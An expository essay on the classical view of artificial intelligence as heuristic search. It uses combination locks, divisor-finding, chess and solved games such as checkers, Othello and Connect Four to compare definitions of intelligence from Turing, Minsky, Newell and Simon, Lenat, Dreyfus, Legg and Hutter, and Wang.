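# Intelligence as Search in Spaces Too Large to Enumerate: The Classical View of AI

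## Problems as search: candidates, tests and trees

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) defines intelligence as "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in a space of possibilities that looks immense beforehand. The definition sums up a view that many leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had held since the field took shape in the mid-1950s. They saw solving a problem as searching among candidate solutions, and intelligence as whatever finds a good one when there are too many to try them all. Researchers have described theorem proving, chess, route planning and the analysis of chemical structures in these terms. A combination lock can introduce most of the vocabulary.

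"Search" here means a computation. In the textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth distinguish it from a robot looking for keys under the cushions and from web search, which looks up existing pages in an index. Most of the candidates in a problem-solving search, such as possible proofs, do not exist anywhere until the search produces them.

### Generators and tests

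A problem in this scheme has two parts, a test and a generator. The test determines whether a candidate is a solution, or how good a solution it is. The generator produces the candidates in some order. The set of all candidates is the search space.

One simple search problem is to find a number, other than 1 and 8,051 itself, that divides 8,051 exactly. The test is to divide and check for a remainder. A simple generator counts upwards from 2 and reaches a solution, 83, on its 82nd candidate. A better generator goes down a list of prime numbers and, with the same test, reaches 83 on its 23rd candidate. It can safely skip the other numbers because a number's smallest divisor above 1 is always prime.

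Not every task comes with a test. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mostly limited his discussion to problems he called well-defined, meaning those with a systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable. Proving a theorem and winning a game with exact rules qualify, but writing a good novel does not, at least until somebody says what counts as good. For some problems, one can tell which of two attempts is better but has no standard for being finished. Minsky pointed out that such comparisons don't define a goal, but if they are consistent with one another they do define progress, so a machine can look for the best solution it can find within a time limit.

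The word "adequate" in Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition allows for solutions that are good enough without being the best. Poole and Mackworth call these solutions "satisficing" and note that people often settle for them. A delivery company, for example, wants a short route but will rarely insist on a proof that no shorter one exists.

According to Poole and Mackworth, a problem usually comes with a description that lets us recognise a solution, but without a method for finding one. Finding a solution can be far harder than recognising it. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, used a combination safe to illustrate this in a 1957 paper about that program. Trying every combination is certain to open the safe, but safes still protect valuables because this would take too long.

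That procedure is exhaustive enumeration, also called brute force. It tries every candidate in a fixed order that ignores where solutions are likely to lie. If the space is finite, it will either find a solution or establish that none exists. Minsky wrote that all well-defined problems are in one sense trivial, because a blind process that runs through all the possibilities must eventually reach any solution that exists, but he added that the process is too inefficient to use on any problem worthy of the name.

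Whether there are too many candidates to try depends on who or what is trying them. Most American safe locks have a dial with 100 marks and take three numbers, which gives 100 × 100 × 100, or 1,000,000, nominal combinations. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that the usable number is lower, because the mechanism tolerates small dialling errors and the design usually rules out part of the dial for the last number. It puts the number of effectively different combinations at between 51,200 and 242,406, depending on the lock. Even 51,200 is too many for a person to try by hand, but a motorised dialler can get through most three-number locks in a night or a weekend.

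### Trees, branching factor and depth

Candidates often have parts, and a generator can build them one part at a time. A search tree is a picture of this process. Here is the tree for a toy lock with two dials, each of which has three settings:

```
start
├── 1
│   ├── 1-1
│   ├── 1-2
│   └── 1-3
├── 2
│   ├── 2-1
│   ├── 2-2
│   └── 2-3
└── 3
    ├── 3-1
    ├── 3-2
    └── 3-3
```

Each entry in the drawing is a node. The first column of numbers shows the lock with one dial set, and the second shows complete combinations, the endpoints of the tree. The branching factor *b* is the number of options at each step, here 3. The depth *d* is the number of steps from the start to an endpoint, here 2.

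The first step leads to *b* nodes, and each further step multiplies the count by *b*, so after *d* steps there are $b^d$ endpoints. The toy lock has 3², or 9. With three dials it would have 27, and with ten, 59,049. A real three-number lock has *b* = 100 and *d* = 3, which gives the nominal million combinations.

A search that builds candidates step by step also passes through the incomplete ones, so the whole tree is a little larger than its bottom row. The full count is $1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$, which is 13 for the toy lock and 1,010,101 for the real one. With 100 options at each step, about 99 per cent of the nodes are endpoints, so people estimating how much work a search takes usually quote $b^d$ and leave out the smaller terms.

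Real problems seldom offer the same number of options at every step. A chess player in check may have two legal moves, and a few turns later forty. IEEE's reference page *Branching factor* explains that the branching factor is then an average. This makes $b^d$ an approximation, sometimes a rough one. Suppose the first step offers 2 options and each leads to 8 more. The tree has 16 endpoints. The ordinary average over the three nodes that branch is 6, and 6² is 36, more than twice the true number. The geometric mean of 2 and 8, which is 4, gives the right number because the counts at successive steps multiply.

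A tree can also count the same situation more than once. In chess, two different orders of moves may lead to the same position, which then appears in the tree twice. The IEEE page gives an example from Atari video games, where a player has between 3 and 18 actions available at every frame. Many of these actions have identical effects, so the average number of different situations that can follow is often barely above 1. Counting options therefore gives the size of the tree, but the number of distinct situations may be much smaller. Similarly, if a safe's dial tolerates small errors, nearby numbers also open the lock, so there are fewer distinct combinations to try.

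### Finding an object and judging a move

For both the lock and the divisor of 8,051, the search ends when the generator produces an object that passes the test. That object is the answer, and how the search found it does not matter.

A proof is also an object, but it has the form of a path. Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), describes the search for a proof as a search through a maze. It starts from axioms and theorems already proved and applies the transformations that the rules allow, and each new expression can then be transformed further. The mathematician knows from the start that the last line must be the theorem, and searches for the chain of legal steps that leads to it. Route planning works the same way, with junctions in place of expressions and roads in place of rules.

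Games with an opponent differ because the player chooses only half of the moves. Suppose that White has two moves, A and B. After A, one of Black's two replies lets White win and the other wins the game for Black. After B, both of Black's replies lead to a draw. Black will answer A with the winning reply, so White should treat A as a loss and B as a draw, and play B. A search for an object would instead stop at the winning endpoint below A, even though Black would not let White reach it.

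A game search evaluates the moves available now. The program works back from the endpoints, assuming at each level that the side to move picks whatever is best for itself, a rule called minimax. A move is sure to win only if the player has a winning answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, so finding one line of play that ends well is not enough.

In most interesting games, the endpoints are too far away for a program to reach by searching. It instead stops partway and applies an evaluation function, which estimates how promising a position is. In chess, the estimate can be based on material, since a player who is a rook ahead will probably win. Humphrys, in *Defining AI as "search"*, a set of lecture notes from Dublin City University, warns students not to confuse such an estimate with a rule for choosing where to go next in the space. Both are called "heuristics", but a program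 may have a poor version of one and an excellent version of the other.

### Heuristics, in two senses

There is a wide middle ground between blind enumeration and knowing exactly what to do. *Searching State Space*, a page of Temple University course notes, places sorting at the fully informed end. A program that alphabetizes a list of names follows a procedure that a human designer has already worked out, so it doesn't need to try different arrangements. AI researchers have mostly worked in the middle ground, using heuristics, which are hints about which branch to take and can be wrong.

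A hint can greatly shorten a search. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial would take 50 billion billion attempts on average, half of the 100¹⁰ combinations. Now suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can turn the first dial until it clicks, then go on to the second. Each dial takes about 50 tries, so the whole safe takes about 500. There are as many combinations as before, but the burglar can now test each dial separately, so the tries needed for each dial are added together rather than multiplied.

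The second safe has no defect, but its owner may have chosen a predictable combination. Random numbers are hard to remember, so some people derive their combinations from words. Blaze's *Safecracking at the NSA* (2008) describes a study that the United States National Security Agency circulated internally in 1993 and later declassified. The study counted 38,720 usable combinations on the government's locks. Guessing that the owner had picked a word cut the likely ones to a few hundred. That guess is often right, but it is useless against an owner who chose the numbers at random.

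Whether both methods are heuristics depends on which of two early definitions one adopts. In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon defined a heuristic as a process that may solve a problem but offers no guarantee of doing so. Guessing words fits this definition, but listening for clicks does not if the defect is reliable, because it then always opens the safe.

Minsky used "heuristic" for any method or trick that improves the efficiency of a problem-solving system, and on that definition both methods count. He denied that "heuristic" is the opposite of "foolproof", and complained that the literature had confused the two. He wrote that imperfect methods are not necessarily heuristic, and heuristic methods are not necessarily imperfect. Going down the list of primes to find a divisor is a heuristic that never fails. A burglar who dials 500 combinations at random and then gives up is using an imperfect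 method that is not heuristic. On a million-combination lock, this works about once in 2,000 attempts. Because it offers no guarantee, it would count as a heuristic on a literal reading of the 1957 definition, though that can hardly have been the intention. It doesn't count on Minsky's definition, because it doesn't make the search more efficient.

The two senses overlap in most practical cases, since the tricks that save the most work tend to be the ones that can go wrong. Whether a method carries a guarantee may also depend on how it is used. The burglar who tries the words first is certain to succeed eventually if he goes on to all the remaining combinations, but not if he gives up after the words, though he uses the same information about owners in either case. Later usage emphasizes that information. Simon already wrote in 1962 of rules of thumb that suggest which paths to try first,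 and Poole and Mackworth call heuristic any extra knowledge, beyond the search space itself, that helps guide a search to a solution. A heuristic, then, is information or a rule that directs search towards likely solutions, often without a guarantee of success.

A reply from a language model, a program trained to continue text, also fits this scheme. The reply is one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) chosen from all possible sequences. The branching factor is the size of the vocabulary, and the depth is the length of the reply. The model is the generator, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If there is a test, it usually comes from a person or another program.

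## The argument that intelligence is selective search

Describing a problem as a search does not explain what intelligence has to do with solving it. A program that looks for a divisor of 8,051 by counting up from 2 is searching, but nobody would call it intelligent. Between 1948 and 1987, several researchers connected search to intelligence, each describing the connection a little differently.

### From Turing to Lenat and Feigenbaum

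Alan Turing connected intelligence with search in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He suggested that many kinds of problems amount to finding a whole number with some stated property. Finding a computer program is one such problem, because every possible program can be given a number. The crudest method is to test the numbers in order, which Turing said works only in the simplest cases. He expected research on intelligent machinery to deal largely with searches of this kind, which he called "intellectual searches".

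In that remark, Turing did not say where a better method would come from. Minsky's general answer in 1961 was that a machine must guide its generator with both what its builders know in advance and what it learns during the search. He had dismissed blind enumeration as too inefficient and did not expect faster hardware alone to make it practical. He also warned that a machine that can tell which of two attempts is better has no advantage over exhaustive search until it can use the comparison to choose its next attempt. It can do this only if the space has some structure that relates promising candidates to one another.

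Newell and Simon turned this practical advice into a scientific hypothesis. In their Turing Award lecture of October 1975, published the next year as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed that people and computers both solve problems by generating symbolic expressions and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. They called this the heuristic search hypothesis and classed it with the cell doctrine in biology, as a short general law based on observation rather than proof. They wrote that the task of intelligence is to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential ...". On their account, a system shows intelligence to the extent that it generates solutions early.

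Newell and Simon were writing about problem solving, and Douglas Lenat extended their claim to discovery. He had written AM, a program that used 250 heuristic rules to look for new mathematical concepts. Lenat (1977), in *Computers and Thought Lecture*, traced what people ordinarily call intelligence to "very efficient searching of an a priori immense space". He found the same kind of heuristic guidance in everyday invention and in the work of scientists and artists.

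Ten years later Lenat and Feigenbaum kept the immense space in the definition but credited success mainly to specific knowledge of the subject, and much less to clever ways of searching. They also added the words "to observers", so the space only has to appear immense to someone watching. In a version they called more cynical, intelligence is in the eye of the "(uninformed) beholder".

### Four premises

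These statements have a common argument behind them, which one can set out in four premises:

1. A problem consists of a generator and a test.
2. For the problems that matter, trying every candidate costs more than any real machine can spend.
3. A system that solves such problems anyway must be using information about where the solutions are likely to lie.
4. Using that information is what intelligence consists in.

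Newell and Simon used the first premise, which looks like a mere definition, to answer a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can inquire into something they don't know, since they would not recognise it if they found it. Plato answered that we recollect what we knew in a previous existence. Newell and Simon answered that a person can have a test without having a generator that immediately produces something that passes it. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but no generator known in 1975, in a person or a machine, could immediately produce a winning strategy.

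The second premise rests on counting the possibilities. Minsky estimated that a complete search of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices. The premise applies only to machines with limited resources. Newell and Simon could imagine a system that explores all the branches of a growing tree in parallel, so that each new level takes no longer than the last, but they set such systems aside because no person or computer facing a real task can do this.

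The third premise holds only for systems that succeed reliably, because a burglar with no information might open a million-combination safe on the first attempt by luck. It also assumes that there is information to guide the search. As Newell and Simon pointed out, if solutions were scattered through a space at random, no system could search it more intelligently than another, though one might be luckier.

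With that repair, the first three premises support the conclusion that anything which reliably solves hard problems is using information about them. They do not show that using information is intelligence, since it could be necessary for intelligence without being the same thing. The fourth premise makes them the same by definition. Newell and Simon were open about this, writing that their analysis "equated" intelligence with the ability to extract and use information about the structure of a problem's space to reach a solution as quickly and directly as possible.

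Ordinary judgements about intelligence support equating it with selective search. Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people do not usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by going through every possibility, even when this works perfectly. People also give little credit for luck. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), imagine a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Every "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player will say yes, unaware that the questioner intends to shoot whoever says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence depends on taking the actions one would expect to succeed, whatever the outcome.

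### Why the amount of search does not measure intelligence

If intelligence is the use of information, its main effect is to make searching unnecessary. Newell and Simon therefore concluded that search is fundamental to how a system solves problems intelligently, but that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. They admitted that this sounds paradoxical.

The example was a simple equation, such as 7*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 18. One possible generator proposes numbers, and the test substitutes each for *x*. Newell and Simon would not call that generator intelligent. A better one compares the equation with the form the answer must have, *x* on the left and a number on the right, and removes the differences. To remove the 2*x* on the right, it subtracts 2*x* from both sides, which leaves 5*x* + 3 = 18. To remove the 3 on the left, it subtracts 3 from both sides, which leaves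 5*x* = 15. Dividing by 5 gives *x* = 3.

Each of these steps leaves the solution of the equation unchanged and brings the expression closer to the required form. The search tree has a branching factor of 1. Newell and Simon write that there were a few trials, but "there was no error". The method searches less than the number-guesser because it uses more of the information in the equation.

Chess showed the same contrast between people and machines. Programs of the 1970s searched trees that sometimes had a million branches or more. Grandmasters played far better, though the evidence Newell and Simon had suggested that they seldom explored more than a hundred branches. They looked about as far ahead as the programs did but considered very few moves at each position.

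A short search may be a sign of intelligence, or the problem may just have been easy. In Newell and Simon's account, a task is a problem because it would take a large amount of search without the necessary intelligence. To judge a solver, one has to compare the search it did with the search it would have needed without that intelligence. Someone who opens the toy lock after trying all nine combinations has searched very little and shown no intelligence, while a chess program that examines a million positions may still have ignored almost all the positions it could have examined. A program that searches heavily can also play well. Newell and Simon thought brute force was a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which searched many millions of positions per second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

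### Dreyfus and the formulation of problems

In all these examples, somebody has already stated the problem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that starting from a stated problem leaves out a large part of human thinking. One of his examples was a transcript that Simon had quoted of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, and only then goes through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the first activity "zeroing in" and the second "counting out".

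Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a player considers considerably fewer than 100 positions in analysing a move. Dreyfus thought this was too few for the player to have found the rook by examining the pieces and their possible defenders. One might reply that the player examines them unconsciously. Dreyfus answered that if unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should continue until the best move comes to mind, and if it is inadequate, the player gains nothing by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He concluded that zeroing in is a different process, in which the whole board influences which part of it looks interesting, although the player never considers most of the pieces one by one.

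The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A fast process might be good at picking out a promising area but bad at following exact consequences, so it would make sense for a slower process to take over. Giving this answer, however, means accepting Dreyfus's point that there are two processes.

Dreyfus also questioned who does the thinking in a problem-solving program. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned its solutions to logic problems. It had twelve operations for transforming expressions. Eight made large changes and counted as essential, and the other four made small changes, such as swapping the order of two terms. The program solved a simplified version of the problem with only the essential operations, then used that solution as a plan for the full version. Dreyfus pointed out that people had sorted the operations into the two classes before the programming began. He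 considered this sorting the insight on which the program's search depended.

Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the text of which is on the website Daily Papert. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm would. Papert has turned out to be right about this. Dreyfus had predicted that progress in areas that needed these human abilities "must await computers of an entirely different sort". One of his examples came from the linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who held that no imaginable program could work out that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is an enclosure for small children. Readers can tell because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes and writing pens. Language models that run on digital computers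 now routinely interpret such sentences.

Dreyfus's description of skilled play has held up better than his prediction. By 1975 Newell and Simon reported that a major source of a chess master's skill is the ability to recognise about 50,000 patterns on the board, which are linked to actions. They described this as substituting recognition for search. It resembles what Dreyfus called "zeroing in", except that Newell and Simon expected programs to do it too.

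Simon had taken up the question of formulation in a 1973 paper on ill-structured problems, which lack a definite test for a solution or a fixed set of possible moves. One example was designing a house. The client's wishes do not define a solution, and nobody could list all the possible houses. But the architect never works on the whole problem at once. The architect recalls a requirement or part of the design that is definite enough to work on, and the result brings the next one to mind. The problem is ill structured as a whole but fairly well structured at any given moment. Simon concluded that the boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems is vague, and that there was no reason to think AI would need unknown techniques to solve the ill-structured ones.

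This is a good answer to the claim that a search can begin only once the whole problem has been formulated, but it does not explain how the architect retrieves the right part of the problem from memory at the right time. Newell and Simon conceded in 1975 that the question of how a system constructs a suitable space and set of moves for a concrete situation was still "very much on the frontier" of research. They also suggested that looking for a better description of a problem is itself a search through possible descriptions.

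That suggestion leads to a regress, because a search through descriptions needs its own generator and test. Lenat and Feigenbaum discussed a similar regress, in which a system searches for a method of searching, and argued that it ends in knowledge the system already has. They also proposed that every task has a "well-formedness threshold", the minimum knowledge needed to formulate it. So one can describe any problem in terms of a generator and a test once somebody has managed to state it. But stating it may be much of the work, and Dreyfus and his opponents came closer to agreeing on this than their exchanges suggest.

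### Definitions with and without resource limits

Someone who accepts the first three premises can still reject the fourth, that using information about where solutions lie is what intelligence consists in. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results. For them it measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and how the agent does so is irrelevant. They made the definition mathematical:

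$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The set *E* contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence, is a weighted average of the agent's performance across all the environments in *E*, with simple environments counting the most.

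The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 to come next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a foundation. Legg and Hutter themselves note a technical weakness. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher.

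The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's. Before each action, it considers every environment in the sum, weighting each by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far. It goes through all the possible futures in each and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because *K* is not computable, and even if it were, the calculation would be hopelessly long.

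AIXI uses information about where the truth is likely to lie, since it favours simple environments, but it doesn't use that information to avoid work. Suppose its task is to name a divisor of 8,051. It can test every candidate internally before it answers, and it scores as well as an agent that tests only primes, because its definition doesn't penalize computation. With an unfamiliar lock, however, each attempt is an action in the environment, which may give less reward for a late success than for an early one, so AIXI gains from choosing its attempts well.

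Universal intelligence therefore penalises wasted trials in the world but not wasted computation. Legg and Hutter acknowledge both points. They write that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data, and that succeeding only in the very long run, for example by trying a vast number of possible solutions, might not take much intelligence.

They consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to mention them. If they are not, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also don't normally divide a creature's abilities by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and reason as well as a human, we would not consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

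The rat is a good argument against defining intelligence as ability per unit of brain, but not against defining it as how well a system does within some limit, because under that definition the rat and the human would come out equal. The argument about more powerful computers is more serious, and it concerns machines that can try every choice. Newell and Simon's account, on which intelligence lies in choosing the next step wisely, was explicitly about systems with limited resources and was not meant to cover such machines.

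The search argument also largely leaves out breadth, which is central for Legg and Hutter. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked in which situations. The simple learner would play terrible chess, but it can learn some regularities in almost any environment, whereas Deep Blue is useless if the rules change. Someone who holds that intelligence is selective search could agree that Deep Blue lacks generality and still consider it intelligent at chess.

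Other definitions keep limits, though of different kinds. Simon's theory of bounded rationality describes decision-makers who settle for good-enough choices because they cannot look infinitely far ahead or connect every problem with every other. Wang notes that Simon used the theory mainly to explain human behaviour and did not make it his definition of AI.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell set a stricter standard, bounded optimality, which Wang summarises as the capacity to produce the most successful behaviour that the available information and computing power allow. Brute force can meet this standard. If a motorised dialler will open a safe overnight and nobody needs the contents before morning, time spent devising a cleverer method may be wasted. Bounded optimality therefore supports using information only where the benefit justifies the time and computing power required.

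Wang himself defines intelligence more strictly, as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He considers "insufficient" a stronger condition than "limited", because a system with limited means can get by if it accepts only tasks it can handle. An intelligent system must be finite, cope with new tasks that may arrive at any moment and have deadlines, and accept tasks of any content. Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, so a program that searches very selectively with a fixed set of heuristics does not qualify. He observes that Simon's programs replaced exhaustive search with heuristic search but did not learn or revise their heuristic functions.

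In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed rating a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had. His measure ignores how much computation a system uses, so a program could test a billion candidate rules for a puzzle without lowering its score, provided it needed only a few examples to learn from.

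For Legg and Hutter, the fourth premise is too narrow because it would deny intelligence to a machine that succeeds everywhere by calculating everything, while Wang would call it too generous because a program could satisfy it with information its builders supplied and never adapt. Wang replies to Legg and Hutter directly in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He grants that every theory idealises, but argues that a theory that leaves out a defining feature of its subject is no longer very relevant to it. He adds that a limited system does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow.

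No experiment can settle which definition is right. Wang suggests judging a working definition by four requirements taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's formula but thinks it does less well on the other two. His criticism is reasonable if the definition is meant to help explain how a real machine or person solves a hard problem. No real machine or person can use AIXI's method, and if a definition ignores how much computation a method needs, it treats a method that would finish today the same as one that would never finish.

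### Three readings of the claim

People who accept all four premises may still mean different things when they say that search becomes intelligence. They may be referring to a threshold of size, a degree of efficiency, or an observer's judgement.

On the threshold reading, search counts as intelligent only when the space is too large to enumerate. Turing's comment about the simplest cases suggests this reading, as does Minsky's reference to problems worthy of the name. The threshold depends on the searcher. A motorised dialler can try every combination on a safe that has too many for a person to try, so opening that safe quickly would be evidence of intelligence in a burglar but not in a machine that had time to try them all.

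The efficiency reading has no threshold for how efficient a search must be. Lenat spoke of "very efficient" searching, but efficiency comes in degrees. One can measure it by dividing the number of candidates a blind search would try by the number the system tried. For the divisor of 8,051, trying only primes instead of every number in turn gives a ratio of about 3.6. For Simon's burglar, who opens the safe with ten clicking dials in about 500 tries, the ratio is 10¹⁷.

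That second figure depends on how one describes the safe. If it is a single lock with 100¹⁰ combinations, the burglar has done far better than a blind search would. If it is ten separate locks with 100 settings each, a blind search would also take about 500 tries. The burglar's whole achievement is noticing that the dials can be treated separately. A ratio of this kind has a definite value only after somebody has fixed the description of the problem, which again raises Dreyfus's question about who formulates it.

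The observer reading is Lenat and Feigenbaum's, though Turing anticipated it in 1948 when he called the idea of intelligence emotional rather than mathematical. An onlooker who cannot hear the clicks sees a burglar open a ten-dial safe in a few hours and concludes that the burglar is a genius. A locksmith who knows about the defect sees the same burglar do the same thing and is not impressed.

The readings lead to different conclusions when computers get faster. Suppose a program finds good solutions by searching selectively, and a later machine can enumerate the same space. On the threshold reading, the program's method would no longer count as intelligent if it ran on the new machine. Its efficiency relative to blind search would not change. Whether observers still called it intelligent would depend on what they had since learned about how it works.

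## When a space is too large to enumerate, and when size does not matter

A faster computer can enumerate some spaces that a slower one cannot, but in a search tree the gain is small because every extra level multiplies the work. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, put the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at about 30. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore give about 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 1,000. A machine 1,000 times faster can search only about two levels deeper in the same time, one move for each side. In general, a machine *s* times faster gains log *s* / log *b* levels, where *b* is the branching factor, so a chess machine a million times faster gains about four levels.

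Shannon took a typical game to last 40 moves by each side. With 10³ possibilities for each move and reply, that gives (10³)⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, ways for a game to go. If he had kept 900 instead of rounding it to 10³, he would have got about 10¹¹⁸. He thought 40 moves was conservative, because players usually resign before checkmate and the machine would have to calculate all the way to checkmate. He added that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This considerably understates the time, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

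### Counting positions and counting games

Shannon's 10¹²⁰ is a number of games, and many different games pass through the same positions. He estimated the number of positions separately, with this formula:

$$\frac{64!}{32!\,(8!)^2\,(2!)^6} \approx 10^{43}$$

The formula gives the number of ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable (eight pawns, two rooks, two knights and two bishops on each side). It includes impossible arrangements, such as those with pawns on their own back rank, and leaves out every position that follows a capture. The computer scientist John Tromp later used random sampling to estimate the number of legal positions at about 5 × 10⁴⁴, which is fairly close to Shannon's estimate.

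The difference between 10⁴³ and 10¹²⁰ matters because a program with enough memory has to evaluate each position only once, however many games lead to it. The table gives both sizes for six games. Some of the figures are simple upper bounds. Each of the nine squares in noughts and crosses is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ positions, and players can fill the squares in at most 9! orders. In Connect Four, players choose among at most seven columns for at most 42 moves, so there are at most 7⁴² games. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann counted its positions exactly, and Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, repeated their count in two and a quarter hours. The checkers positions come from Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, who solved the game in 2007, and both Othello figures come from *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023).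 Tromp published an exact count of Go positions in 2016. Victor Allis estimated the number of Go games by assuming 250 options at each of 150 moves.

| Game | Positions | Source | Possible games | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | at most 19,683 | 3⁹ | at most 362,880 | 9! |
| Connect Four (7 × 6) | 4.5 × 10¹² | Edelkamp and Kissmann | at most 3 × 10³⁵ | 7⁴² |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Schaeffer and colleagues | 10⁴⁰ (move choices) | Minsky |
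| Othello | 10²⁸ | Takizawa | 10⁵⁸ | Takizawa |
| Chess | 10⁴³ | Shannon | 10¹²⁰ | Shannon |
| Go (19 × 19) | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Tromp | 10³⁶⁰ | Allis |

Estimates of the number of possible games are rough. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) puts an Othello game at about 60 moves with an average of 10 options each, which would make 10⁶⁰ games, a hundred times Takizawa's figure.

A game too large to enumerate at the start may also become small enough partway through. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, strong Othello programs examine hundreds of millions of positions per move in the middle game and still have to estimate who is winning. With 20 to 30 moves left, they can search the whole remaining tree and play perfectly.

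### How checkers came within reach

In 1961, Minsky used checkers, with its 10⁴⁰ move choices, as one of his examples in arguing against blind enumeration. He wrote that a full search of chess would take impossibly long even if all the particles in our galaxy formed one parallel computer running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays. Yet in 2007, Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, which the team began in 1989.

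Faster hardware helped, but the team succeeded because it could leave out nearly all of the 10⁴⁰ move choices. Even at 10¹⁸ choices per second, a computer would take about 300 trillion years to get through them all.

One reason is that solving a game can mean several things. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) distinguishes three. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the starting position. It is weakly solved if we also know a strategy that achieves this result, and strongly solved if we know an optimal strategy from every legal position, including those that arise only after mistakes. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), however, counts a game as weakly solved once the value of the starting position is known.

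We can sometimes prove something about a game's result without any search. Shannon considered a version of chess in which a player may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position in which White had no winning move, so Black has none either. White can therefore get at least a draw. The option to pass makes the tree larger than that of ordinary chess, but the proof doesn't require searching any of it. The proof also doesn't provide a strategy, since it doesn't show White how to play after passing.

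Schaeffer's team solved checkers weakly, which takes much less work than solving it strongly. To prove that White can draw, one needs to find only a single good reply to each move Black might make. The options multiply only at Black's turns, so a tree with $b^d$ endpoints shrinks to about $b^{d/2}$. If the program always tried the good move first, this would reduce 10⁴⁰ endpoints to about 10²⁰. Proving that the game is a draw takes two such searches, one for each side. The team's search also used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result.

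The second saving came from working backwards. The team started from finished games and built a database with the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. Using the minimax rule, it marked each position as a win or a loss once the results of the positions that could follow it were enough to determine which. Positions still unmarked at the end were draws. A game of checkers starts with 24 pieces, and the search from the opening could stop as soon as captures had reduced them to ten, because the database already contained the result.

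Othello has about 20 million times as many positions as checkers. Takizawa weakly solved it in 2023 and found that, like checkers, it is a draw with perfect play. The paper includes one perfect game, and Takizawa confirmed that if either player departs from it at any point, the software can play the other side and get at least a draw.

Allis and James Allen independently solved Connect Four in 1988, showing that the first player wins. Programs could soon work out the best move in any position, but according to Böck, people believed that a complete table of results was infeasible. An earlier team had estimated that its method would take 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes of memory. Böck produced the table on consumer hardware in 2025. It takes up 89.6 gigabytes, or about a sixth of a bit per position. The table can be this small only because the results contain many regularities, which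 the file format uses to compress them.

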